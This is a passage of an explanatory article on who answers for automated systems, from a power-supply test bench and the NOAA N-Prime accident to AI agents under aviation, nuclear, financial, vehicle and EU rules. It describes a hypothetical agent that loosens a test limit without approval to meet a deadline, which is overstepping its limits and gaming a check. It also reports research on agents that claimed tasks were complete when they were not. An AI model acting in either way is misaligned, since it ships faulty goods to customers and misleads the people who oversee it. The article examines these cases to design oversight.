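# Human accountability for automated systems, from test equipment to AI agents

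## What it means for a person to answer for an automated action

Human accountability for automated systems concerns who must explain what a machine or program does when no person directs each step, and who must bear the consequences. It applies to factory test machines, autopilots, trading software and, increasingly, AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and take a series of actions with software tools in pursuit of a goal. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have all studied it, often using different words for the same thing, so a simple case helps to define the terms.

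Suppose a company makes power supplies. A test bench, a set of measuring instruments controlled by a script, measures each unit's output voltage and compares the reading with a stored upper limit. The product specification sets that limit at 5.25 volts, but a technician preparing the bench for a new model types 5.52. The bench now passes units it should reject, and the company ships 200 of them before a customer complains. The error lies in the bench's configuration, meaning the settings, connections, permissions and physical set-up that determine what a system does when it runs. The bench still measures and calculates correctly.

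At least five people had a part in those shipments. A production director chose to replace manual inspection with an automatic bench. The technician configured it. A test engineer approved it for use on the new model. An operator, the person who runs or supervises an automated system while it acts, stood beside it during the shift. A programmer at the firm that built the bench wrote software that accepts any number as a limit, without warning when the number looks odd. One person might fill most of these roles in a small workshop, but in a large company the five might work in different departments, and each could blame someone else with some justification.

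Responsibility, accountability and liability are different, although everyday speech treats them as much the same. Responsibility is the duty to do a task or see it done, and a manager can divide it and delegate it. Here the technician who mistyped the limit was responsible for entering it correctly. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept the consequences, and it rests on an identified person or organisation. If the company's procedures name the head of quality as the person who answers for every product release, she has to account for the 200 units even though she did not test them herself. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. If one of the units overheats and injures someone, the claim for compensation will usually go to the company. Settling one of these does little to settle the others. Dismissing the technician would not compensate the injured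 person, and the company could pay that compensation without explaining why the check missed the error.

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes a rough traditional rule for ordinary machines. The operator answers for what the machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it has a flaw. This is fair because the operating manual lists what the machine will do, which lets the operator control it. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle answers for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker does. Under this rule, the factory answers for the faulty power supplies, since the bench ran to specification. The rule picks out the deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) over the developer (the organisation that builds it), but it does not settle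 whether the director, the technician, the engineer or the operator should answer within the factory.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the discussion of human control concerns where a person stands in relation to the system's "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve actions or intervene while the system runs. On the test bench, the operator might have to press a button to release each unit, the bench might release units itself while the operator stands by with a stop button, or it might run overnight in an empty building.

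*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, 2026) uses causation to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their view, a person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without them, while a person on the loop stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override its output. On this account, the two roles differ in kind, and oversight proper belongs to the person on the loop. The practical difference appears when the person does nothing. Production stops if the operator at the release button walks away, but faulty units keep going out if the operator at the stop button walks away.

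In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. That shift would change what the person can fairly answer for. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the result. People monitor poorly over long periods. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

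The phrase "human in the loop" causes a good deal of confusion because it has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm and needs the skill and time to notice trouble and take over. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential action and needs the authority to approve or refuse it and enough information to decide. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback or labels that developers use to train the model further. Someone who labels images for a training set is a human in the loop in this last sense, but may never learn what the finished system does or have to answer for it.

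Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents now do all three jobs. One click on an "approve" button can be a safety check, a grant of authority and a piece of training data. A policy that only requires a human in the loop therefore guarantees little, because it doesn't specify which of these jobs the person has.

### Levels of automation

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are coarse categories. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale of ten levels. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The scale below follows the version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The loop terms on the right are added here.

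| Level | What the system does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still stop or undo the action |
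| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Mostly out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | Out of the loop |

A single number is too crude to describe how automated a system is, because designers can automate each of its functions to a different degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

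The test bench shows why this is useful. It takes every reading, compares it with the limit, and marks the unit as a pass or a fail without help, so gathering, analysis and decision are all fully automatic. Suppose an operator still has to sign a release form before a batch leaves the building. Acting is then at level 5 or below, and the company can truthfully tell an auditor that a person approves every shipment. But the operator signs because the screen shows the word "pass", and the wrong limit had already caused the error during analysis, two functions earlier. Baum and Laux call the relation between person and system complementary if each forms a judgement independently, and hybrid if the person's judgement partly consists of what the system has presented. The operator's judgement here is hybrid, and the signature adds almost nothing to the bench's result. For the signature to add more,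 the company would have to give the operator a reading and the specification to compare.

Critics have complained that the levels do not tell designers how automated a system should be. Sheridan replies in his book that the original paper was never intended to do so. The FAA chapter, however, advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, a system should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. It also advises that the system always make clear whether the person or the computer is supposed to perform a task.

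### What an AI agent changes

The bench is scripted automation, meaning that someone wrote down in advance each action it can take or the rule that produces it. The results may still surprise people, but an investigator who works backwards from a faulty unit will find a line in a file and, if the records are decent, the name of the person who typed it.

An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps. Suppose the factory hands its testing to an agent and tells it to clear the backlog of untested units by Friday. The factory also lets it edit the limit file, because each product model needs different settings. The agent finds that many units fail by a small margin, writes a note saying the limit looks out of date, and changes it to 5.52. The same units go to the same customers, but this time no technician mistyped anything, and nobody at the factory or at the agent's developer specified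 the change.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' reduced need for human specification is a core benefit and also a source of risk, since no one can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take. This freedom also makes the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" harder to apply. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that these terms developed around systems with identifiable points at which a person can step in. An agent produces a stream of minor actions whose combined effect can be severe. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of delegating if she reviews every item, but if she only checks overall patterns from time to time, she may notice a breach of confidence long after it happened.

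Baum and colleagues' proposal draws on Sheridan's account of a supervisor's work, which consists of planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Because agents are much harder to monitor, the proposal puts more emphasis on planning and teaching beforehand, when the person sets rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, and on inspection and learning afterwards. The person can still intervene during the run, under conditions they fixed in advance.

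### The responsibility gap

If nobody specified the action and nobody could realistically have watched for it, perhaps nobody can fairly answer for it. Matthias made this argument in 2004 about machines that learn.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if that person had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With ordinary machines, the specification and the manual give somebody that control, as with the candle.
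3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to its surroundings. The programmer, who once could explain every line, becomes the "creator" of something whose exact workings she does not know and cannot check for errors.
4. Such a machine learns partly by trial and error, so its builder has to permit mistakes and cannot engineer them all away.
5. Supervision often cannot restore the lost control. The machine may have better information than the supervisor or act too fast, or an expert supervisor may cost too much.
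6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which no one has enough control to take responsibility. He imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the stop, because the lift had altered its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Blaming the manufacturer would therefore be unjust, but blaming nobody would leave a gap in responsibility. Matthias's claim that in some cases no one is responsible is stronger than the familiar complaint, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, that complex technology makes it difficult to identify the responsible person.

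The third premise needs some adjustment for today's AI agents, but the argument still holds. Unlike Matthias's lift, the models inside these agents typically do not retrain themselves while they work. But an agent's steps depend on the instructions, files and web pages it encounters, so its developer is hardly better able to predict a particular action than the lift's manufacturer was.

The main reply is that Matthias looks for control at the wrong moment. Nobody chose the particular action, but people chose to deploy the system, configure it and permit it certain things, and they had alternatives. Matthias comes close to conceding this in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but sets this aside as a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative. He also dismisses statistical knowledge,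 arguing that knowing 97% of lifts perform near their optimum is no guarantee against error and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But a building owner needs the error rate to decide whether to install the lift, and an owner who knows the rate and goes ahead has accepted the failures it implies. The sixth premise is weak for the same reason. Society may be unable to do without learning machines, but a particular company can nearly always refuse a particular agent or give it fewer permissions.

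Baum and colleagues develop this reply into a positive account, which they call strict moral answerability. The principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, owes an explanation for what the agent does regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They acknowledge that this involves moral luck, since two managers can set up the same agent with equal care and only one of them ends up explaining a disaster. That seems tolerable when the duty is to explain and put things right, but much less so when punishment follows, because Matthias's worry about injustice still applies there.

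The reply works well for the factory's agent. The agent had to read the limit file to test the units, but somebody chose to let it change the file too, and could have refused. If the agent had had read-only access and had altered the limit through an unknown software flaw, blame would be much harder to assign, though the company would still owe its customers an explanation. The reply also assumes that the person who answers for the action had an opportunity to take precautions. A shift supervisor who receives an agent with its permissions already set, and cannot change them, had no such opportunity. In that case, whoever granted the permissions must explain the altered limit, and the company needs to know who that was.

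## Naming who answers before the system runs

If a company waits until something has gone wrong to find out who granted a permission, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Regulated industries therefore try to name that person in advance. Aviation makes the person at the controls responsible, while financial rules extend responsibility to the programmer and the chief executive. Each arrangement works only to the extent that the named person can influence what the system does, and each makes people responsible for some things they can't control.

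### One person with final authority

US rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. That authority includes departing from any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as needed to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot must explain the departure in writing if the FAA asks.

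Under the legal definition quoted by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, someone must designate the pilot in command before or during the flight. But Speciale and Venhuizen point out in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often don't cover practical questions, such as who is in command when more than one pilot is in the cockpit.

A pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and can refuse to take off, switch off the autopilot or divert to another airport. But the pilot cannot control how the manufacturer built the automation or how much of it the manufacturer disclosed. Boeing's original manuals for the 737 MAX did not describe MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor and that contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Making one person answerable in this way suits systems in which that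 person can overrule both the machine and everyone else present. A factory that did the same with an operator who had only a stop button would make the operator responsible without giving them that authority.

### Only licensed people may act

US nuclear rules start with who may operate a plant's controls. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), as published in the eCFR, the company that holds a plant's licence "may not permit the manipulation of the controls" by people without an operator's or senior operator's licence, with a narrow exception. Paragraph (j) lets people use other equipment that could affect the plant's power level or reactivity (the balance of the nuclear chain reaction) "only with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

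A technician therefore has to tell the operator and wait for approval before adjusting such equipment. The operator learns of the change before it shows on the instruments and cannot later claim ignorance.

Paragraphs (k) to (m) ensure that somebody is there to ask. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant runs, and the company must designate senior operators to direct the others. A site with one reactor in operation needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. When workers load or move fuel, a senior operator must supervise directly, and the company may not give that person any other duties. This rule prevents the common failure in which a supervisor is assigned but is busy with something else.

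The operator can refuse consent, but usually depends on the technician's description of the work. For example, an operator who agrees to a routine adjustment cannot see that the technician has the wrong procedure open.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has added an optional licensing route for new plants, known as Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Its counterpart to paragraph (j), in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, no longer mentions knowledge and consent. People may use the equipment as long as a qualified operator is monitoring plant conditions. An operator might therefore discover a change on a screen instead of agreeing to it beforehand, which moves that person from in the loop to on the loop.

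The same rule permits load following, in which a reactor's output rises and falls with demand, if an operator or an automatic system can immediately reject a demand that would threaten safe operation. The automatic system can be a control system or a protection system with extra-cautious settings. During load following, the monitoring requirement for other equipment does not apply.

The law firm Perkins Coie describes "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones. Under eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability*, the general licence stops applying to a person who leaves a post that may involve the controls. If the plant has to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, a senior operator or a generally licensed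 operator must still approve the departure first, whereas a pilot acts and explains afterwards.

Part 53 shifts accountability away from reactor operators and towards designers. If an automated control system wrongly accepts a demand, the people who chose its settings and the company that holds the licence answer for the error. That is defensible for a reactor whose design the NRC has reviewed in advance. A company that deploys an AI agent seldom has comparable evidence about how the agent will behave, so it has a weaker case for replacing consent with monitoring.

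### The people who design the automation

Trading algorithms can send an order before any operator has time to read it. FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers under government supervision, therefore requires the people responsible for building them to register as securities traders. Its Rule 1220 covers anyone at a member firm who is "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification of an algorithmic trading strategy" in shares and some related securities, as well as anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. They must pass an examination, and registration makes them subject to FINRA's discipline.

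FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) explains that a firm should have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the product is designed to comply with the rules. A junior programmer who writes code to a lead developer's instructions can stay unregistered.

A lead developer decides what an algorithm can do and strongly influences how thoroughly the firm tests it. The developer has less control after release, when a trader can change the parameters, an operations team can install the wrong version, and the market can behave in ways the tests did not cover. The rule also covers only people associated with a member firm, so it excludes programmers at an outside software supplier.

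AI agents widen that last gap because much of their behaviour comes from a model that another company trained. The idea of "significant modification" applies better to agents. Someone who rewrites an agent's standing instructions or gives it a new tool has changed what it will do, possibly without writing any code. A company could reasonably treat that person as a designer.

### A senior executive answers for the controls

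Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires brokers with access to an exchange to keep their risk controls under their own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

A personal signature gives the person who sets the budget a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the controls, but it does not help that person find a fault in the code. The chief executive of Knight Capital signed a certificate in March 2012, about five months before faulty trading software cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC later found the certificate defective because it stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply, not that its controls complied.

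The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime relies on a continuing duty instead of an annual certificate. Each senior manager in a bank or other covered firm has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the regulator act against a manager who did not take "such steps as a person in the senior manager's position could reasonably be expected" to take.

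The word "reasonably" limits the duty to roughly what a manager can control, but managers still have to check what they are told. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's failed computer migration of 2018. A supplier had confirmed that it was ready to run the new system. Although Abarca did not control the supplier's work, he did control how much proof of its readiness the bank demanded. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank obtained enough assurance.

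Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that this kind of duty can apply to AI agents unchanged. Regulation assumes that people can foresee risks and put controls in place, and agents make both harder. They report that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, has suggested that it is unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, although its Mills Review of 2026 left the question to future reform of liability rules. They also point out that firms have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because doing so collects evidence against the firm, while a firm that barely monitors its agent can plead ignorance. The reasonable-steps test can counter this incentive only if regulators also treat a failure to monitor as a breach.

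### Duties that move with the mode of operation

The person in the driving seat of a car with a self-driving feature can stop being its driver partway through a journey. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore moves the duty when the mode changes. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". If the system needs someone to watch the road, that person is still the driver and answers for the driving.

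Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", likely a manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the Act's safety test. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding. They keep other duties, such as insurance. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, a request to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

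The Act fits duty to control more closely than the other rules do, since the person in the seat loses the duty when the car takes over the driving. Its weak point is the handover back to that person. Someone who has been reading for an hour becomes answerable when the transition period ends, whether or not they have understood the traffic around them, so a lot depends on how long a period the car must allow. The self-driving entity also has incomplete control, since it cannot make an owner replace worn tyres. No court has yet applied the full scheme, which the government has planned to bring into force in the second half of 2027.

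An AI agent that stops partway through a task and asks for help makes a transition demand too. A company that uses such an agent needs to decide who receives the request, how long that person has to answer, and what the agent does in the meantime.

### Dividing the duty for AI agents

The EU's AI Act splits the duty between two organisations. Article 14 obliges the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider") to build it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking), override the output and stop the system. Article 26 obliges the deployer to give this work to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority". This is stricter than a rule that only requires a human in the loop,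 because an employee who can see a problem but may not stop the system lacks the necessary authority.

Reed and colleagues read most of the duties in Article 26 as duties of care. The deployer must set up competent oversight and monitoring, but does not guarantee that no harm will occur. The one duty they treat as absolute is to suspend the system when the deployer has reason to consider that its use may present a risk.

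These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that edits limits on a test bench for power supplies would probably fall into neither group, so the factory would have to adopt the arrangement voluntarily.

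Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment and to make people meaningfully accountable for what it does. It gives different duties within the organisation to leaders who set goals and permitted uses, product teams who build and monitor the agent, cybersecurity staff, and users. It also asks for a clear division of duties with outside suppliers. This is more detailed than Article 26.

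Neither scheme can give the responsible person knowledge they lack. Reed and colleagues observe that a model's developer knows its general weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, while the organisation using it knows the task but may never learn of the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts work together. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated user as the main responsible party and regulating its suppliers too.

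Organisations have tried to use this lack of knowledge as a defence. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. As Reed and colleagues recount, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, saying that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

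### Answering in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who oversees an agent must be ready, before it acts, to answer for its conduct. She does this by setting what they call a normative agenda, a written and revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent works. It includes the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations that should guide it when no rule applies, and the triggers for handing a decision back to a person.

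The example of a research leader's correspondence agent shows why it matters to write down priorities. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal would alarm a reviewer. But if the leader has written down that supervising students is a priority, she can judge the whole week's refusals against it.

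The philosophical argument starts from forward-looking responsibility, a duty attached to a role to guard against harm, as a surgeon must in an operation. For someone overseeing an agent, guarding against harm means setting an agenda of what her role requires her to protect, inspecting the agent's results against it, and revising it. Baum and colleagues conclude that an overseer who does this well fulfils her duty and has nothing further to do in that role. If the agent then causes harm, the test is whether her agenda suited her role and whether her inspections matched the risk. She need not have foreseen the particular action.

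This demands more than a written agenda. The agent's behaviour has to change when the agenda changes, the overseer has to be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, and her revisions have to reach the agent promptly. If an organisation cannot meet these conditions for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues say it should postpone deployment. They acknowledge that current practice is sobering, citing work by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed it was not.

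The step from "guarding against harm" to "setting and revising an agenda" is the most doubtful. An overseer might also need to warn the people affected, or keep up the skills needed to take over. Baum and colleagues could reply that a good agenda would include these, but then the agenda covers whatever the duty requires, and the overseer learns less from the claim about what to do.

Baum and colleagues describe an overseer who sets her own agenda. This is hard to apply in a company, where one manager may set the deadline, another the permissions and a third the budget. Baum and colleagues do accept that deployers and developers have duties too, so several parties may answer for the same harm. They think having several responsible parties is easier to manage than having none, which is plausible as long as each party has a different question to answer.

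### Why clinicians keep the final decision

In health care, the person accountable for a decision mostly still makes it. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use medical AI (*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, 2026). Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions.

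Their reasons were partly technical. Clinicians want the same input to produce the same result, but one participant described asking a system several times which clinical trials a patient could join and getting sometimes four and sometimes none. Another participant raised liability, explaining that a surgeon may not trust the tool because surgeons are "on the hook". Aránguiz Dias and colleagues summarise US malpractice law as holding doctors responsible both when they follow a harmful recommendation and when they ignore a helpful one. This gives doctors good reason to insist on making the decision themselves.

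A person can keep the decision while an automated system does some of the work. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. It is unclear from the interviews whether five minutes is enough for an independent judgement.

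Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also describe how clinicians can end up with the duty by default. Developers call their systems mere tools, the organisations that introduce them cite the vendor's promises, and the clinician remains liable either way. This resembles a moral crumple zone, except that the clinician usually has real authority to reject the output.

The sample was small and recruited partly by referral, and most participants were researchers or developers. The remark about surgeons came from a professor of biomedical engineering. The study's claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings is also too strong. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, and its maker has said it accepts liability for the device's performance. For that narrow task, the developer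 took on both the decision and the duty to answer for it, much as happens under the Automated Vehicles Act.

### An allocation for the test bench

Several of these rules can apply to the factory's agent. Suppose the agent may load the specification's limits for each product model and propose other changes to the limit file. As with equipment that affects a reactor, a change needs the knowledge and consent of a qualified person, here the test engineer on duty. If no test engineer is available, the agent cannot change the file. The test engineer may consent only to limits within the specification, and a looser limit has to go to the design engineer as a change to the specification. The head of quality certifies the arrangement once a year.

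| Duty | Named role | Authority the role needs | Evidence that the person exercised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the agent runs, and for what purpose | Production director | Power to refuse or end the deployment and to move deadlines | Signed decision with the purpose, known error rate and an expiry date |
| Set each product's limits | Design engineer | Sole right to change the specification | Signed revision with the measurements behind it |
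| Grant and remove the agent's permissions | Bench technician | Control of the agent's accounts and files; right to refuse a request for access | Dated list of permissions; a trial in which the agent tried to exceed them and failed |
| Consent to changes in the limit file | Test engineer on duty | Access to the specification and raw readings; right to refuse even if work falls behind | Each request with the specified value and the engineer's decision, including refusals |
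| Watch the run and respond to alerts | Shift operator | A stop control that also holds shipments | Record of alerts and stops; regular stop drills |
| Inspect results afterwards | Quality engineer outside production | Access to all records; power to quarantine stock | Retests of sampled units; signed findings |
| Give notice of changes to the AI model | Named contact at the developer | Advance knowledge of updates; permission to tell customers | Dated notices, matched to the factory's own retests |
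| Answer to customers for every release | Head of quality | Power to stop any shipment and suspend the agent | Annual certificate listing the checks she relied on and the faults they found |

Suppose the agent sends a request on Thursday night to raise the limit from 5.25 to 5.52 volts to clear the backlog by Friday. The test engineer checks the specification, finds 5.25 and refuses. If the test engineer thinks the rejected units are sound, the design engineer has to decide whether to change the specification. If the backlog can't be cleared by Friday, the production director has to move the deadline and sign the decision.

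Suppose the technician left the agent with unrestricted access to the file, and it made the change without asking. The technician has to explain the permission, and the director has to explain why she let the agent run without seeing trial results. The head of quality answers to the customers. The shift operator has to explain how she responded to any alerts, but not the limit, because her screen showed only the word "pass". In a small workshop, one person might hold several of these roles, but someone who neither set the permissions nor approved the change should do the inspection afterwards.

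## Checking and signing for the configuration of test equipment

Companies usually ask the people they have named to sign for their work. A sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person that someone did or checked a step. Independent verification is a check by a person or method that does not rely on the work or word of whoever did the step. Both leave a name on a form, so an auditor who reads only the form can't tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal for test equipment, meaning hardware or software that measures, checks or handles a product without being part of it, because a badly configured test bench can still report a pass and a badly configured stand can look normal.

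### Twenty-four missing bolts

On Saturday 6 September 2003, a Lockheed Martin crew in Sunnyvale, California, was preparing to adjust an instrument on the weather satellite NOAA N-Prime. To reach the instrument, they had to tilt the satellite onto its side with a turnover cart, a stand that holds a satellite by its base. All 24 bolts that should have fastened the cart to the adapter plate under the satellite were missing. According to NASA's *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004), the satellite slipped off when the tilt reached 13 degrees and fell about three feet to the floor. The fall injured nobody but badly damaged the satellite, on which NASA had already spent an estimated $223 million.

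Another team, which worked on military weather satellites, had removed the bolts. It shared a storage area with the NOAA team and sometimes borrowed its equipment. In late August it began converting the cart for its own use and took out the bolts, then noticed a red tag warning of a faulty floor jack. Repairing its own cart seemed easier, so it abandoned the conversion. It left the adapter plate in its usual place and added no tag about the missing bolts. The NOAA team replaced the jack on 4 and 5 September and cleared the red tag, which had been the only visible warning of a problem with the cart.

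Lockheed's rules did not require the military team to report what it had done, because each user had to verify the cart before using it. That check is a sensible last safeguard, but Lockheed had made it the only one, so nobody was accountable for the state of the cart between jobs.

The written procedure told the responsible test engineer, who directed the work, to "assure" the cart's configuration, and he did this by reading paperwork from an earlier operation. The lead technician who normally prepared the cart for him was absent after a dispute over the engineer's requests for work on the satellite without proper paperwork. The lead technician on duty signed for the cart without checking the bolts. At about 6:30 someone phoned the company's quality inspector, who was on his way to a job in another building. He entered the hall at 6:42 and stamped steps he had not seen. The lift most probably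 began at 6:45.

The inspector's stamp could still have been valid even though he arrived late, because the procedure let inspectors verify a step after the crew had finished it, as long as the work could still be checked. The empty holes were visible until the satellite covered them. Rather than delay the lift, he trusted the crew.

A government representative had to attend every movement of the spacecraft. The engineer called him at home that morning, and he told the crew to go ahead without him. He arrived at 8:25, almost an hour after the spacecraft fell. The investigation board concluded that he did not know about the requirement. It also thought his presence might not have prevented the accident. Nobody notified the safety representative.

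The crew also came close to finding the error by chance. A supervisor remarked on empty bolt holes, but the engineer seems to have thought he meant a neighbouring joint, where crews deliberately fill only 44 of 88 holes. Technicians wiped the plate with alcohol, including the places where bolt heads normally stick up. Crew members noticed that the job was going more smoothly than ever, but none of them asked why.

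### From the crew to the government

The board sorted its findings into four levels, using a method for classifying human error that starts with the people nearest the accident.

At the first level, unsafe acts, the board listed the engineer's reliance on old paperwork, his dismissal of the remark about the holes, the technicians' failure to notice them, the two signatures given without a check, and the absence of the safety representative. The second level covers the conditions that made these acts more likely. The crew considered the job routine, the engineer was available for only half a day, and the two programmes handed equipment over informally. The crew had no proper briefing as a group, and its procedure was full of handwritten changes.

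At the third level, supervision, managers had brought the job forward from the following Wednesday and put a crew together in a hurry. They had also repeatedly let inspectors stamp steps afterwards and let work proceed without safety staff. At the fourth level, the organisation, the board found that Lockheed gave safety and quality too few resources, with three inspectors shared between the two programmes. It also found that Lockheed had no effective process for controlling the configuration of shared equipment.

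The board applied the upper two levels to the government too. NASA's quality staff handled problems that others raised but seldom inspected anything unasked. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks contractors' work for the government, had recorded several improper stamps, but its auditors still reported that the plant was healthy. The representative who waived his inspection was a former head of product assurance at Lockheed, and he tended to settle problems directly with his old colleagues. NASA had also encouraged rapid changes to schedules and staffing between the last two satellites, which the board thought might have given Lockheed a reason to take more risk.

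The agency's written complaints show that the false stamps were a habit, but some of the other findings have less support. The suggestion that fatigue played a part rests only on the early start, since no crew member reported being tired, and the board admitted that it was difficult to link the general climate at the plant to the accident. The engineer and the inspector have to explain their signatures, and because the false stamps were a habit, their supervisors also have to explain why they had accepted similar ones before.

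### What three signatures are worth

Suppose that a careful look at a piece of test equipment misses one configuration error in ten. If three people each look for themselves, and their mistakes have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all three miss an error is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three people check independently and each misses 10% of errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If only one person checks and the other two sign because they trust the first, 100 in 1,000 get through. The signed forms look identical in both cases. None of the three people who signed for the turnover cart had checked it.

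Most real checks fall somewhere between these extremes, because people who look for themselves may still share a source of error. Suppose that all three people miss the same 2% of errors, perhaps because they work from the same outdated drawing, and that each person misses 10% overall. About 2.05% of errors would then get through, some twenty times as many as with fully independent checks. A fourth person with the same drawing would reduce this only to about 2.00%. Giving one of the three a different drawing or method would help more.

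The cart could have been checked another way. The procedure called for checking the torque on the bolts, which is impossible if the bolts are missing. A form that requires 24 torque readings is much harder to fill in from memory or on trust than one that requires a stamp next to the word "assure".

NASA's board recommended a ban on sign-off "without personal cognizance", precise definitions of words such as "assure" and "verify", and central records for shared equipment. It also recommended requiring the project office's approval for any waiver of a quality, safety or government sign-off. The ban is the weakest of these by itself, because the procedure already required signers to check and supervisors had tolerated signing without checking. Inspectors also need the authority to hold up a crew that is ready to lift, and enough time to use that authority.

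The same is true when software does the checking. An AI agent that confirms a limit by reading its own earlier note repeats the engineer's mistake, and having a second agent read the same note makes the check almost no more reliable.

### The mirror that matched the wrong template

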